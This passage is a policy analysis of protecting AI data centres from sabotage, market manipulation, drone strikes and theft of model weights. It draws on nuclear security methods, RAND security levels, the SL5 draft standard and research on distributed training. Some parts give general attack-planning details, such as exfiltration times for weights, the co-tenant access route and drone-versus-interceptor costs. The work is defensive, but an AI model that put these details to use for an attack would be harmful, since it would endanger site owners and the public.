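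A company that has sold its capacity has a duty to offer power. Stronghold Digital Mining ran a Pennsylvania power station and used some of its electricity to mine bitcoin on site. It agreed to pay about $1.4 million after FERC investigated its failure to offer power that it had promised to PJM. An AI data centre next to a power station could create the same conflict, because the owner may earn more from running the computers than from selling power to the grid.

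#### Speculative connection requests

Developers often ask several utilities for a connection and build wherever they can get power first. If three utilities each count the same one-gigawatt campus, their combined forecast shows three gigawatts of new demand. The grid operator PJM uses forecasts to decide how much capacity to buy, so data centres that nobody builds can raise the price of capacity. Requests for these data centres also delay real projects in the connection queue.

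Utilities can discourage speculative requests for power by charging for them. After AEP Ohio began requiring new data centres to pay for at least 85% of the power they request, even if they use less, requests fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13. The size of the drop suggests that many of the requests that disappeared were speculative, though some may have been for real projects that could not accept the terms. A 2025 Texas law requires large customers to disclose duplicate requests in the state and pay at least $100,000 for an initial study.

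Filing requests in several places is ordinary shopping around. It could become manipulation if, for example, the owner of a power station filed sham requests to inflate the demand forecast and raise its revenue. No such case is publicly known.

#### Federal enforcement

Two federal cases, neither involving data centres, concerned the same kind of scheme as the compute index example. In 2012 Constellation Energy agreed to pay $245 million after FERC's investigators concluded that it had made unprofitable electricity trades to move prices in favour of its larger financial positions. The next year a JPMorgan subsidiary agreed to pay $410 million over its bidding in California and the Midwest.

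FERC and the CFTC divide the policing of market manipulation, which can leave gaps. In 2013 a federal appeals court overturned a $30 million FERC penalty against a gas trader because he had traded futures, which only the CFTC may police. To detect a scheme that combined electricity, chip rentals and futures, the two agencies would need to share information.

### Trading on an outage

Someone planning to damage a data centre could first bet that its owner's shares will fall or that chip rents will rise. No publicly known case involves AI infrastructure, but people have tried this with other targets. In April 2017 a man bombed the team bus of the German football club Borussia Dortmund after buying options that would gain value if the club's shares fell. The bombs injured a player and a police officer. A court convicted him of attempted murder and sentenced him to 14 years in prison.

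The nearest case in energy, which did not involve violence, began in June 2000, when Reliant Energy Services shut down most of its California power stations for about two days. Prosecutors said the company wanted to create the appearance of a shortage and raise the price of electricity it had already agreed to buy. They charged it under the Commodity Exchange Act, which also governs futures, and in 2007 it agreed to pay $22.2 million to resolve the case.

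The same law could apply to a saboteur who traded compute futures. Prosecutors would normally have to prove that the trader could influence the price, intended to do so and caused an artificial price. The defence might argue that the price was not artificial because the chips had stopped working. Prosecutors could answer that sabotage is not a legitimate force of supply and demand, but no court appears to have ruled on this in a case involving a data centre.

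The law is less straightforward when a saboteur trades shares. American insider trading law generally requires that the trader deceived someone or broke a duty of trust. An employee who sabotaged a site and then sold the company's shares would probably break such a duty, while a stranger might not. European Union law is clearer because its ban on insider dealing expressly covers people who have inside information through their involvement in crime. In either place, prosecutors could charge the attack itself as arson, criminal damage or computer crime, which would usually carry a longer sentence than insider trading.

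Prediction markets could let people bet on an attack more directly. The CFTC has proposed a framework for deciding when contracts on war, terrorism, assassination or unlawful activity are against the public interest, according to FIA.

Trading on advance knowledge of an attack is hard to prove. In late 2023 two American law professors reported unusual bets against Israeli shares before the Hamas attack of 7 October. The Tel Aviv Stock Exchange replied that the professors had overstated one profit a hundredfold by confusing shekels with agorot, the Israeli equivalent of cents. Israel's securities regulator found no evidence that anyone had traded on advance knowledge. Investigators would also struggle to identify such trades after an attack on a data centre, because many investors bet against AI companies for unrelated reasons.

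## How security planning differs from ordinary asset protection

A company that guards a warehouse usually plans for thieves and vandals, and it weighs the cost of guards and fences against what it could lose itself. Nuclear plants and other high-security sites use a stricter method, developed largely at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government nuclear weapons laboratory. Its main test is whether guards can reach an intruder before the intruder completes the attack. That test still works for a person climbing the fence of an AI data centre, but it is much less useful against drones, the copying of model weights or a cut in supply. It also deals with one site at a time, whereas Ukraine overwhelmed Yandex by hitting three sites.

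### The conventional method

*Risk Assessment Methodology for Protecting Our Critical Physical Infrastructures* (Biringer and Danneels) describes how Sandia adapted its method to civilian sites. The planner starts by listing the events that would be unacceptable, the equipment whose loss would cause them and the harm each would do. The planner then writes a design basis threat, which describes the attackers the site must withstand, including their number, their tools and weapons, how they operate and what they are willing to do. The planner needs this description to judge whether the site is secure, because protection that would stop three burglars might not stop a trained squad.

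For American nuclear plants, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets the design basis threat. Whitehead, Potter and O'Connor (2007), in *Nuclear Power Plant Security Assessment Technical Manual*, consider outsiders, insiders and the two working together, and assume that any of them may use force, stealth or deceit. The site's protection then has to do three things:

- **Detect:** a sensor or a guard notices the intruder, and a person confirms that the alarm is real. An alarm that nobody has checked does not count as detection.
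- **Delay:** walls, doors and locks slow the intruder down. Delay counts only after detection, because until then no guards are on their way.
- **Respond:** enough guards arrive at the right place and stop the intruder.

Suppose an intruder needs 240 seconds after the alarm to reach the equipment and damage it, while the guards need 300 seconds to confirm the alarm and get there. The guards arrive a minute too late to prevent the damage, however capable they are. If the owner adds barriers that take 90 seconds to get through, the intruder needs 330 seconds and the guards arrive with 30 seconds to spare. Moving the sensor outwards so that the alarm sounds 90 seconds earlier would have the same effect. A stronger fence outside the sensor wouldn't help, because an undetected intruder has no time limit for getting through it.

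A report from Sandia National Laboratories criticises the traditional practice of adding up delay times with little regard to uncertainty. Suppose the guards arrive, on average, 30 seconds before the intruder finishes. If the guards' time and the intruder's time each varied independently with a standard deviation of 30 seconds, the guards would still be late in about 24% of attacks. Guards who arrive in time must also win the fight. With a 95% chance of detection, a 76% chance of arriving in time and a 90% chance of winning, the protection works only 65% of the time.

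A site is only as well protected as the weakest route into it. Whitehead and colleagues give the example of an expensive vault door in a wall that someone could break through with hand tools in a few seconds.

#### The risk formula

Biringer and Danneels combine the chance of an attack, the quality of the protection and the size of the loss in one formula:

R = P<sub>A</sub> × (1 − P<sub>E</sub>) × C

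R is the risk, P<sub>A</sub> the likelihood of an attack, P<sub>E</sub> the probability that the protection works, and C the loss if it fails. Suppose an owner would lose $1 billion if an attack succeeded, the chance of an attack is 2% a year, and the protection works 90% of the time. The expected loss is 0.02 × 0.10 × $1 billion, or $2 million a year. If the protection worked 95% of the time, the expected loss would halve, so on these figures the owner should pay up to $1 million a year for the improvement.

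The likelihood of attack is the least reliable number in the formula. In *Risk-Informed Management of Enterprise Security*, Durán, Wyss and colleagues argue that for rare, extreme attacks the uncertainty can span several orders of magnitude. If the 2% could as easily be 0.2% or 20%, the expected loss could be anywhere from $200,000 to $20 million a year, a range too wide to be much help in setting a budget. Norman Rasmussen, who led the 1970s study that established modern risk assessment for reactor accidents, concluded that the same approach could not quantify the risk of deliberate attack.

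The terms also affect one another. Attackers choose targets where they expect to succeed and do a lot of damage, so weak protection or large potential losses make an attack more likely. Better protection at one site may send the attacker to another. Whitehead and colleagues warn that an absence of attacks does not prove that the protection is deterring anyone. This applies to the American data centres that nobody has yet attacked.

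Nuclear designers often avoid estimating how likely an attack is by assuming that one happens and concentrating on whether the protection works. Durán and colleagues prefer to estimate how difficult an attack would be. They score the resources needed to prepare and carry it out on five levels, from those the general public can easily get to those of elite forces or states. The manager then deals first with the attacks that would do the most harm for the least effort. *Empirical Risk Analysis Methodology for Adversarial Threats against Critical Infrastructure* adopts the same measure. These scores stay valid when an attacker's motives change, but they can only rank projects. An owner deciding how much to spend in total still needs some idea of how likely an attack is.

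### Losses beyond the owner's

The $1 billion in the example is the owner's loss. Suppose an outage would cost society $20 billion by stopping payments, hospital software and other companies' work. With the same odds, society's expected loss is $40 million a year. The improvement from 90% to 95% is then worth $20 million a year to society but only $1 million to the owner. If it costs $5 million, a sensible owner turns it down, and everyone else is worse off.

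Nobody has a good estimate of the social loss for a real AI data centre. One person told Bloomberg Government that AI is now part of so many apps that "it's hard to understand how many things might become unusable". The social loss isn't always larger than the owner's loss. If customers can move to a competitor within an hour, the competitor gains much of what the owner loses. The social loss should exceed the owner's loss by the most where customers have no alternative.

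Competition makes the gap worse. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argues that an AI company that spent enough to stop Chinese state hackers would risk falling behind its competitors. It calls the resulting underinvestment a market failure, because the public would also suffer if a rival state stole a powerful model. The argument is about theft, but it also applies to sabotage, since spending time and money on barriers delays the next cluster. The formula cannot determine who should cover the difference between private and social loss, because that is a political question.

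### Attackers with the resources of a state

Biringer and Danneels advise planners to build the design basis threat from police and intelligence contacts, local crime reports and past incidents. This is reasonable for burglary, which happens often enough to leave a record, but these sources would not have warned a cloud company in the Gulf of the 2026 drone strikes.

A state can also target every part of the protection at once. It can recruit an insider who never sets off an alarm, hack the alarm system, or wait years for a good moment. The owner can respond by writing a more demanding design basis threat, but at some point it will describe an attacker that private guards could not defeat. American nuclear regulation limits what plant owners must plan for. They must defend against the NRC's design basis threat, but they do not have to design for an attack by an enemy of the United States.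 Data centre owners have no equivalent rule separating their responsibility from the government's.

#### Drones

The timing test relies on barriers to slow an attacker between the alarm and the target. A drone flies over them, so almost all the delay disappears. At 180 kilometres an hour, it covers 15 kilometres in the 300 seconds that the guards in the example need. The site would have to detect the drone 15 kilometres away, far outside its own land, to give them that long. Even guards who arrived on time could do little without a way to stop an aircraft.

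Adding 90 seconds of doors and walls, which protected the site from the intruder on foot, makes no difference against the drone. The owner has to rely on earlier warning, someone who can stop the drone in the air, or reducing C, the loss if it gets through. Ordinary security budgets go mainly toward keeping attackers out, so measures that limit the loss tend to be neglected.

### Lost compute

An insurer of an ordinary building thinks mainly about the cost of repairing it. At an AI site, the cost of idle chips can be much larger than the cost of repairs. The Institute for Progress put the capital cost of a data centre using Nvidia's H100 chip at about $45,000 per chip in 2024. Spread over four years, that is $11,250 a year. Electricity costs only about 5% as much, so a site that has to stop saves very little.

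For a site with 100,000 such chips:

- A day's stoppage wastes about $3.1 million of capital.
- Six months' stoppage wastes about $560 million, probably more than the land, walls and roof cost.
- The $148,000 of damage at the Mesa substation equals a little over an hour's stoppage.

Repair bills are a poor guide to how much an owner should spend on protection. An owner who considered only the cost of the equipment would protect the expensive chips and skimp on cheap parts whose failure can stop the chips from working.

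Lost time can matter even more to a developer than lost capital. If a developer lost the use of its main cluster for seven months, it would return with the same machine, while the largest cluster would have doubled in size at the recent rate of growth. Insurance could pay for the idle chips but could not make up the lost time. The setback would be much smaller if rivals were also delayed.

### Stolen weights

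Planners at nuclear plants generally treat sabotage as harder to prevent than theft. Whitehead and colleagues explain that a saboteur may only need to get in, while a thief must also obtain the nuclear material and get out. Guards who reach the vault too late may still catch a thief on the way out.

The owner of stolen model weights has no such second chance. A thief can copy the weights over the network, and because the owner still has the original, nothing is visibly missing. A two-terabyte model with a trillion weights would take about four and a half hours to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. The thief might be a hacker abroad or an employee with a valid pass, and neither would set off the intruder alarm.

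Shah and Feldman (2026) point out that an attacker could also get in by renting space in the same building. American and Chinese companies lease space in the same commercial data centres, and someone with a tenant's access could plant a spying device nearby or alter hardware. A fence around the building does not stop a tenant who is already inside, so the owner also needs barriers between tenants and has to decide whether to refuse some tenants altogether.

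### Attacks that never reach the site

China withheld gallium without having to get past any guards, and a trader could distort a chip-rental index from an office on another continent. Better fences would not stop such attacks, so P<sub>E</sub> for them would stay at zero. The data centre can still bear the loss, through a delayed delivery or a higher bill.

Defending against supply and market risks is partly the job of departments other than security. Purchasing staff can check parts and keep a second supplier, and finance staff can look at how an index works before signing a contract tied to it. If a company leaves security to the people who hire guards, it may find that nobody has compared these risks with the risk of a break-in. Planners can assess all of these risks with the same formula, but the design basis threat then has to describe a ministry or a trading firm as well as a person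 with tools.

### Why spare capacity fails against intent

Engineers protect a service from accidents with redundancy. Suppose a company runs six sites, each of which is out of action 1% of the time, and can cope with losing two. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least three are down together is:

20 × 0.01³ × 0.99³ + a negligible amount for four or more ≈ 0.00002, or 0.002%

The 20 is the number of ways to choose three sites from six. The company would be short of capacity for about ten minutes a year, which is excellent reliability.

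An attacker can try to make three sites fail together instead of waiting for a coincidence. If the attacker raids each site once, and each raid has an independent 70% chance of success, the chance that all three succeed is 0.7³, or 34%. If the attacker can raid any surviving site once more, the chance of success rises to 91% for each site and 75% for all three.

The 0.002% is a share of time and the 34% is a share of attempts, so they are not directly comparable. Suppose an attacker tries once every ten years, raiding each site once per attempt, and a successful attempt closes the three sites for three months. The company would then be short of capacity about 0.9% of the time, which is more than 400 times the share caused by accidents.

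Yandex's drills, which took one data centre out of service at a time, prepared it for accidents. Real raids are not independent, because the first may put the defenders on alert or use up their interceptors. The spare sites still help, since the attacker has to succeed three times instead of once, but the 0.002% figure does not measure safety from attack.

### Planning for an attacker who chooses

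Operations researchers at the US Naval Postgraduate School developed a method for this problem. Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2006), in *Defending Critical Infrastructure*, argue that a system which survives any single random failure may still not survive an intelligent attack. They replace the odds of failure with a game in which the attacker moves first and the operator then makes the best of what is left. In simplified form, this attacker-defender model is:

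max over attacks [ min over ways of running the system ( cost to society ) ]

The inner part of an attacker-defender model finds the operator's cheapest way to run the damaged system, counting unmet demand as a cost. The outer part finds the attack that raises that minimum cost the most, given how many targets the attacker can hit. A defender-attacker-defender model adds an earlier move, in which the defender chooses what to protect within a budget. Alderson, Brown and colleagues (2011) worked out a version for a transport network in *Solving Defender-Attacker-Defender Models for Infrastructure Defense*.

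Suppose a company has one site with 40 units of computing capacity and three sites with 20 each, and its users need 70 units. The table shows the shortfall after the worst possible attack, assuming that hardening makes a site invulnerable.

| Defence | Attacker can disable two sites | Attacker can disable three |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 50 |
| Harden one small site | 30 | 50 |
| Harden the large site | 10 | 30 |
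| Build another small site | 10 | 30 |
| Harden the large site and build a small one | 0 | 10 |

Hardening a small site achieves nothing, because the attacker will choose other sites. Hardening the large site and building a new small one work equally well, so the company should choose whichever costs less.

The model can also include infrastructure that the sites share. If two of the small sites depend on the same power connection, an attacker who can disable two targets could take out 80 units, and the shortfall with no defence would rise from 30 to 50. Giving the two sites separate connections would then help as much as hardening the largest site. A planner who assessed each site separately could easily miss this.

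Brown and colleagues use such models to criticise the ranked list of important assets, which military planners traditionally protect from the top down. Planners who use a ranked list assume that the best three things to protect are the best two plus one more. Their counterexample is a town that would station a single bomb-disposal truck in the centre but might station two trucks in two other places, leaving none in the centre. A government list of "most critical" data centres could have the same flaw.

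In the models, the attacker knows the system perfectly. Brown and colleagues defend this assumption as prudent, because a less informed attacker can do no worse damage, and they found that public sources often contain everything needed to plan a devastating attack. The defender may have to guess the size of the attacker's forces, so Brown and colleagues recommend running the model with several sizes, as in the two columns of the table.

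Worst-case planning can justify any budget if the imagined attacker is powerful enough. The models are therefore more useful for deciding where to spend a given sum than for deciding how large it should be. They also require information that companies keep private, such as where spare capacity is and which sites share a supplier. An outsider, including a government, could not build a good model of American AI compute without the companies' help.

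### Security levels for AI

The closest thing AI companies have to a common design basis threat comes from RAND, an American research organisation. Its 2024 report on securing model weights defines five security levels by the attacker that a developer could probably stop:

| Level | Attacker | Resources of such an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 and a few days |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, up to $10,000 and several weeks |
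| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders | Ten people, up to $1 million and several months |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, up to $10 million and a year |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, up to $1 billion and several years |

Belfield (2024) wrote in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that no company then met even SL3 on RAND's security scale. That judgement is more than two years old, but the gap between that level of security and SL5 is large. The scale measures protection against theft, so a company could reach a high level and still be easy to disable.

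The draft SL5 Standard, whose supply-chain rules also cover altered chips, is an attempt to turn the top level into building instructions. The task force behind it wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. To do that, they would need to have built the right rooms already. Thiergart and colleagues take most of the facility rules from those for the rooms in which the American government handles its most secret intelligence:

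- **Enclosure:** all equipment with access to protected models sits in a "Red Zone", whose walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier. It has no windows unless safety codes require them, and shielding stops radio signals from leaking out.
- **Entry:** people pass through a small chamber with two interlocking doors, so that nobody can slip in behind someone else.
- **Staff:** only people with the highest of five levels of clearance may enter without an escort, and at least two must be present at all times.
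- **Alarms:** guards must respond within five minutes if secret material is out in the open, or 15 if it is locked in approved containers.

A running AI cluster can't be kept in a safe, so the five-minute limit would presumably apply. The guards in the earlier example also took five minutes (300 seconds), which is fast enough only if the barriers behind the first sensor hold for longer.

The network rules are stricter. Red Zone systems have no connection to any outside network. The model weights are kept in a smaller "Weight Enclave" within a single building, where the hardware limits how fast data can leave. Copying out a two-terabyte model would take an afternoon at one gigabit per second, but about six months at one megabit per second. That delay gives the owner time to notice a thief who has defeated every other protection.

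The draft's aims include availability as well as secrecy and protection from tampering. The facility rules that apply depend on whether the owner is worried only about stolen weights and keys or also about sabotage. A sealed room with vetted staff protects against a human saboteur as well as a thief, but it would not by itself keep the site running after a drone strike or a four-day power cut.

### When secrecy and availability conflict

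Owners keep a secret safer by having fewer copies of it in fewer places, and keep a service running by doing the opposite. Suppose each site that holds the weights has a 1% chance a year of losing them to a thief and a separate 1% chance of destruction, all independent:

| Sites with a copy | Chance of theft from at least one | Chance of losing every copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 2% | 0.01% |
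| 6 | 5.9% | One in a trillion |

A second copy is worth keeping because it makes total loss a hundred times less likely while only doubling the small risk of theft. Later copies add to the risk of theft but give little more protection against accidents. The last column is too optimistic if an attacker deliberately targets the copies. Encrypting a backup and keeping its keys elsewhere eases the tradeoff between theft and loss, since a thief would need both the backup and the keys. But the backup cannot serve users until the keys arrive.

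Training across several sites is harder to reconcile with secrecy. Under the SL5 draft, data above the enclave's bandwidth limit has to travel between buildings on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues admit that this may make distributed training infeasible. As a speculative example, they suggest training in which sites exchange updates once a day by courier. They leave open whether encrypted long-distance links could ever be safe enough from a state. Until someone settles that question, a developer that follows the draft may have to put its most valuable training run in one building, which would make it easier to attack with missiles.

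Serving customers causes a similar problem, because a machine with no outside connection cannot answer the public. The SL5 network is meant for developing, training and using models inside the company. The draft's main use case is a laboratory close to automating its own AI research, where using a model internally may be worth more than selling it. A company that also wants to sell the same model must run it on machines that are less isolated, and the weights are then only as safe as those machines.

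Security rules can also slow recovery. After a fire, an owner wants every electrician in the building, but the two-person rule and the escorts limit how many can work at once. The federal guidance that the draft builds on warns that requiring two people to approve an action can be risky when safety demands an immediate response. A device that erases its keys when someone tampers with it protects the secret but stops working, which may be the saboteur's only goal. Owners can reduce these problems by clearing repair crews in advance and practising with them, though this means less secrecy.

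### Do nuclear plants, ports and grids already plan this way?

Other industries have long done much of this. The NRC, rather than the owner, decides what a nuclear plant must withstand, and its risk calculation defines loss as harm to society. Designers also identify "target sets", combinations of equipment whose loss together would probably damage the reactor core, rather than treating simultaneous failures as an unlikely coincidence. Plants test their guards against mock attackers, though Whitehead and colleagues note that these exercises are expensive and too few to estimate probabilities reliably.

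Sandia National Laboratories (2026) recently developed a guide to vulnerability assessment with Xcel Energy, an American utility that runs nuclear plants. *Assessment of Physical Security Modeling and Simulation in the Vulnerability Assessment Process* (Byrum, Pickrell and colleagues, 2025), written for the NRC, examines the computer models used in these assessments. Britain's nuclear regulator sets the outcome that operators must achieve and leaves them to prove that their protection achieves it, according to a guide from the Nuclear Institute, a professional body.

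The approach has also spread beyond nuclear power. The US Justice Department worked with Sandia on the National Institute of Justice's *A Method to Assess the Vulnerability of U.S. Chemical Facilities* (2002). American ports have had to assess threats and write security plans since the early 2000s, as have owners of the most important substations since the Metcalf shooting. Brown and colleagues tested their models on the national oil reserve and an electricity network. In *Critical Infrastructure Systems of Systems Assessment Methodology* (2006), DePoy, Phelan and colleagues had already concluded that methods that considered physical security separately needed to change for large infrastructure.

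Data centre owners could therefore borrow a great deal from nuclear security, including the lesson of planning for it early. Sandia National Laboratories' *Advanced Delay Technologies* (2024) describes security as a significant operating cost for existing reactors and recommends designing barriers into new ones to reduce that cost. Many AI campuses are still under construction, so their owners could do the same.

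In the AFCOM survey, 84% of respondents said they had changed their physical security requirements in the past 12 to 24 months, most commonly by adding surveillance, vetting vendors and contractors more strictly, and strengthening perimeters. These measures are conventional, and the survey does not show how well they work. *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that the industry had mostly treated AI data centres like traditional ones, and proposed a separate framework in which physical access is one of six layers.

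The comparison with nuclear power fails in several ways, however. An operator who fears an attack on a reactor can shut it down to make a release of radiation less likely, but shutting down a data centre causes the disruption a saboteur wants. Stolen nuclear fuel is missing from the owner's stock, and the thief has only the amount taken, whereas stolen model weights can be copied without limit and the owner may never know.

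The AI supply chain is also narrower than the nuclear one. Belfield counts between six and 59 manufacturers worldwide for each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters control, but only one to three companies at many stages of AI chip production. Guarding the finished site therefore addresses less of the problem than it does for a power station.

AI sites also change faster than the plans for protecting them. A reactor's layout changes little for decades, so a careful assessment stays useful for years. An AI campus may double its capacity, replace its chips and switch from training to serving users before anyone has finished reviewing its design basis threat.

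## Hardening, dispersal, air defence and spares

The cheapest protection for a data centre's customers is a copy of their data stored elsewhere, which worked for Amazon and Yandex customers. Stronger buildings, extra sites, secrecy, air defence and spare parts cost more, and there is less evidence that they work. The UAE is reportedly considering several of these measures for its planned five-gigawatt AI campus, which Iran has threatened to strike.

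### The redesign of the UAE campus

The original plan was a single campus of ten square miles in Abu Dhabi. In September 2026 Reuters reported that the Emirati authorities were quietly revising it, in an article carried by The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Reuters relied on six anonymous people, including an American official, a Western diplomat and industry executives. Some details had more support than others:

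- **Dispersal:** four sources expected a network of data centres across the country.
- **Air defence:** three said the redesign included drone and missile interceptors and jamming equipment.
- **Mountain sites:** two said officials might put the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains.
- **Stronger buildings:** one expected blast-resistant concrete and additional backup power and cooling.

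Reuters could not find out how close the authorities were to a final plan, or how the changes would affect costs and timing. Warner (2026) notes in *UAE infrastructure moves underground* that Dubai is also considering underground construction for its new airport.

G42, the Emirati company leading the project, told Reuters that work was going to plan. It added that the details were "subject to continuous review" for security and resilience, but neither confirmed nor denied the changes.

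Both accounts may be true. Two of the sources expected the first phase, a one-gigawatt cluster costing $30 billion, to go ahead with some added protection from air attack, and only the rest to move elsewhere. The Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah (2026) reported that building had continued after the companies took steps to protect their workers at the height of the war. In December G42's data centre company finished two buildings for the first 200 megawatts (Nagraj, *UAE–US AI Campus*, 2026) and began preparing them for use (Telecompaper, *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*). This supports G42's statement about the schedule, but the later phases could still change.

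### Hardening

Thick concrete can protect equipment from fragments, nearby explosions and many drones, but a heavy missile may still get through. During the war, Ukraine has put stone-filled cages and concrete shelters around large grid transformers. Its officials say the shelters have saved transformers from drones but do not reliably stop missiles.

An underground hall protects the chips much better, but their heat still has to reach the surface. Fans would have to move about 55,000 cubic metres of air a second to remove one gigawatt of heat if the air warms by 15°C. Cooling equipment and power lines therefore remain partly exposed. An attack could still shut down the site, but the owner would probably keep the chips and could restart once cooling and power were restored.

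Owners can divide the cooling into separate units with some spare capacity, so that damage to one does not stop the others. Fire walls, good drainage and sealed cooling also matter, given the water damage at Amazon's sites and the concern about soot at Yandex's. A second power feed helps if it comes from a different substation and can carry the full load, but it requires a second set of transformers, which are already scarce.

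Hardening can be worth its cost where the danger is high. Suppose it adds 5%, or $1.5 billion, to the $30 billion first phase in Abu Dhabi, and a successful attack would destroy half the investment. The owner breaks even if hardening reduces the chance of that loss by ten percentage points over the life of the site. A reduction that large is conceivable in the Gulf, but an owner in Iowa would struggle to justify the expense.

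The delay caused by hardening a site can cost more than the concrete. If the $30 billion has to pay for itself over four years, each year of use is worth $7.5 billion, so leaving installed chips idle for three months would waste about $1.9 billion. The owner can avoid much of this loss by ordering the chips later, but its rivals would still gain three months.

### Copies of data and spare capacity

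Yandex says only customers without backups on its platform lost data. Before the strikes, customers had to enable backups themselves. They are now on by default, though customers can opt out, according to ServerNews' *Доступ более чем к 97 % данных Yandex Cloud восстановлен* (2026). The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Russia’s Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost* overstates the change by describing Yandex as "forcibly" applying backups.

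Backups are cheap compared with most other protection. Cloud storage typically lists at around $20 per terabyte per month, so a second copy of the roughly 100,000 terabytes that Yandex's customers may have lost would have cost them about $2 million a month in total. A copy of a two-terabyte AI model would cost about $40 a month, though each extra copy gives thieves another target. The copy should be in another region, because the strikes on the UAE damaged two of Amazon's data centres in the same region. Laws that require data to stay in the country can make this difficult.

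Backups keep a service running only if the company also has computers to run it on. After Ukrainian strikes in six regions, Russian cloud servers were running at 90% of capacity and companies were looking for data center space in Kazakhstan, according to *Russian companies are allegedly looking abroad for data centers* (Udinmwen, 2026).

If a company has *n* equal sites and wants to survive the loss of *k* of them, its sites can be at most (*n* − *k*)/*n* full:

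- With six sites, it can lose one if they are no more than 83% full.
- With six sites, it can lose two if they are no more than 67% full.
- At 90% full, it needs ten sites to survive the loss of one.

Leaving a third of 100,000 AI chips idle would waste about $375 million a year, based on the Institute for Progress's figure of $11,250 in capital costs per chip per year. A company can avoid most of that waste by training models on the spare chips and switching them to serving customers in an emergency. The main drawback would then be a delay to its next model.

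### Training across several sites

A developer that loses its only training cluster has to stop training, even if it has copies of the half-trained model. If it spreads training over several sites, the surviving sites might continue, but the distance between sites can slow training badly.

When conventional training is split between sites, the chips combine their results at every step, so they often have to wait for messages from the other sites. *Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap* (Papavasileiou, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2026) simulated two data centres with 8,192 chips between them. When the sites were less than 10 kilometres apart, the chips could do almost all their communication while computing, so they lost little time. At 1,000 kilometres, training on Nvidia's H100 chips took about 26 times as long as it did with the sites almost side by side. The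 slowdown was only fourfold on the older A100 chips, which compute more slowly, so waiting adds proportionally less to the total time.

More bandwidth hardly helped in a smaller simulation, because a signal takes about five milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres through fibre, whatever the link's capacity. The researchers, who work for the optical fibre maker Corning, recommend placing sites 10 to 100 kilometres apart, where they found a faster type of fibre helps most. One fire probably wouldn't damage two sites that close together, but they might share a power grid, and one drone raid could reach both. Ukraine hit three Yandex sites in four days, even though they were hundreds of kilometres apart.

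Another method gives each site different layers of the model. Poor links between sites can make this up to 24 times slower than training in one cluster, according to *Bandwidth-Aware and Cost-Efficient Pipeline Parallel Scheduling in Geo-Distributed LLM Training* (2026). The method also offers little protection by itself, because if one site is lost, the others cannot continue without its layers.

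#### Letting each site work alone

A method called DiLoCo avoids most of the waiting. Each site trains its own copy of the whole model for many steps before sharing its changes. In early versions, every site still had to wait for the slowest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) removed that requirement. Its method divides the chips into independent groups, which can be in different places. A central program merges changes from the groups that are ready and sends back the result. If a group fails, the others carry on, and the failed group gets an up-to-date copy of the model when it returns.

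The Google researchers simulated clusters in which each chip failed about once a year. At that rate, a cluster of 1.2 million chips has a failure every 26 seconds. The table shows how much of the cluster's time went into useful training.

| Independent groups | 150,000 chips | 1.2 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (conventional) | 88% | 58% |
| 2 | 94% | 70% |
| 4 | 96% | 82% |
| 8 | 98% | 88% |
| 16 | 99% | 93% |

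The models performed about as well as conventionally trained ones. With 1.2 million simulated chips, a five-billion-parameter model trained in eight groups averaged 69.8 on text tests, against 69.7 for the conventional version. On image tests it scored 58.6, against 59.4. The largest model in these experiments had nine billion parameters, far fewer than the leading developers' models have. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the same method has been used to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions over links of only 2 to 5 gigabits a second.

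The simulated chips came back after failing, but a bombed site might not. If a developer permanently lost one of eight equal sites, the remaining seven would need about 14% longer to finish the same work. The developer might be able to replace the lost chips partway through training. Douillard and colleagues added groups during training without harming the model, and also mixed two generations of Google's chips. A developer could therefore use whatever chips it managed to rent, which would help during a shortage.

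An attacker could also cut the links between sites. Reddy (2026), in *A Link Budget for Learning*, simulated four sites training a very small model. When each site missed 2% of the exchanges, the model's final error rose by 0.8%, which was within the margin of uncertainty. When they missed more than a fifth, it rose by 6.7% if the outages were short and 15.9% if they were long. Deliberate cuts would probably cause long outages. In a single early-training run of a larger model, missing 20% of exchanges made the result about 2% worse, however long the outages lasted. Both models were too small to show how outages would affect a frontier model.

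The evidence is good enough to justify developing distributed training as a protection, but nobody has publicly shown a large training run surviving the loss of a whole site. Developers would also have to reconcile distributed training with the draft SL5 security standard, which restricts the links that such training needs.

### Concealment

Since the strikes, Yandex has been moving parts of its cloud to a growing number of independent sites. ServerNews says only that they are in the Russian regions, and the Tom's Hardware headline calls them "secret availability zones". A few racks in an ordinary building are fairly easy to hide, but doing the work of a whole data centre might take many such rooms, and more landlords, technicians and suppliers would then have to keep the secret.

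A very large site is much harder to conceal. Epoch AI can estimate the size of American campuses from satellite images, permits and company statements, and a hostile state can also use spies. Iran apparently found the Abu Dhabi campus before it opened. The campus's exact location was not public when Iran's armed forces released a video that included a map of it. The caption read "Nothing stays hidden from our sight". Two people later confirmed to Reuters that the site was near Al Dhafra Air Base.

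Secrecy may still help against a lone extremist or an enemy with poor intelligence. But it prevents customers from checking whether two zones are far enough apart or depend on the same substation. Secrecy also conflicts with the advice of Hickey and colleagues that operators should tell possible attackers which civilian services they support. A company that relies on secrecy should assume that an enemy will eventually find the site, and keep copies elsewhere.

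### Air defence and jamming

Radar and interceptors can stop drones and missiles before they reach a data centre, but drones are cheap enough to send in large numbers. Estimates of the price of an Iranian Shahed drone usually range from $20,000 to $50,000. At $35,000 each, 100 drones would cost an attacker $3.5 million. The table shows the rough cost of firing two interceptors at each drone.

| Interceptor | Approximate price | Cost against 100 drones |
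|---|---|---|
| Patriot PAC-3 MSE missile | $4 million | $800 million |
| Small laser-guided rocket | $30,000 | $6 million |
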